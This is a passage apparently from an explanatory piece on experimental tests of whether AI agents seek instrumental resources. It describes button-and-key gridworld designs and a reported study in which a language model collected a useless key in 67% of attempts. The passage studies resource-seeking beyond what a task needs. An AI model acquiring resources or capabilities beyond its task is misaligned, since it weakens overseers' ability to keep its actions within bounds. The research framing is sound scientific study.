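If the program chooses gems, habit becomes the better explanation, provided the program has learned that the button would have delivered a key. The experimenter can check this by putting the undevalued copy in a room with a locked chest worth more than the gem, where it should press the button to get the key.

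Arghal and colleagues used a simpler test that may detect a weaker attraction. They gave a language model grids with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of attempts. They also ran the same grids without the key, a necessary control because a model may prefer one route anyway. But a habit of moving towards keys could produce the same preference, so researchers would still need the buttons to rule that out.
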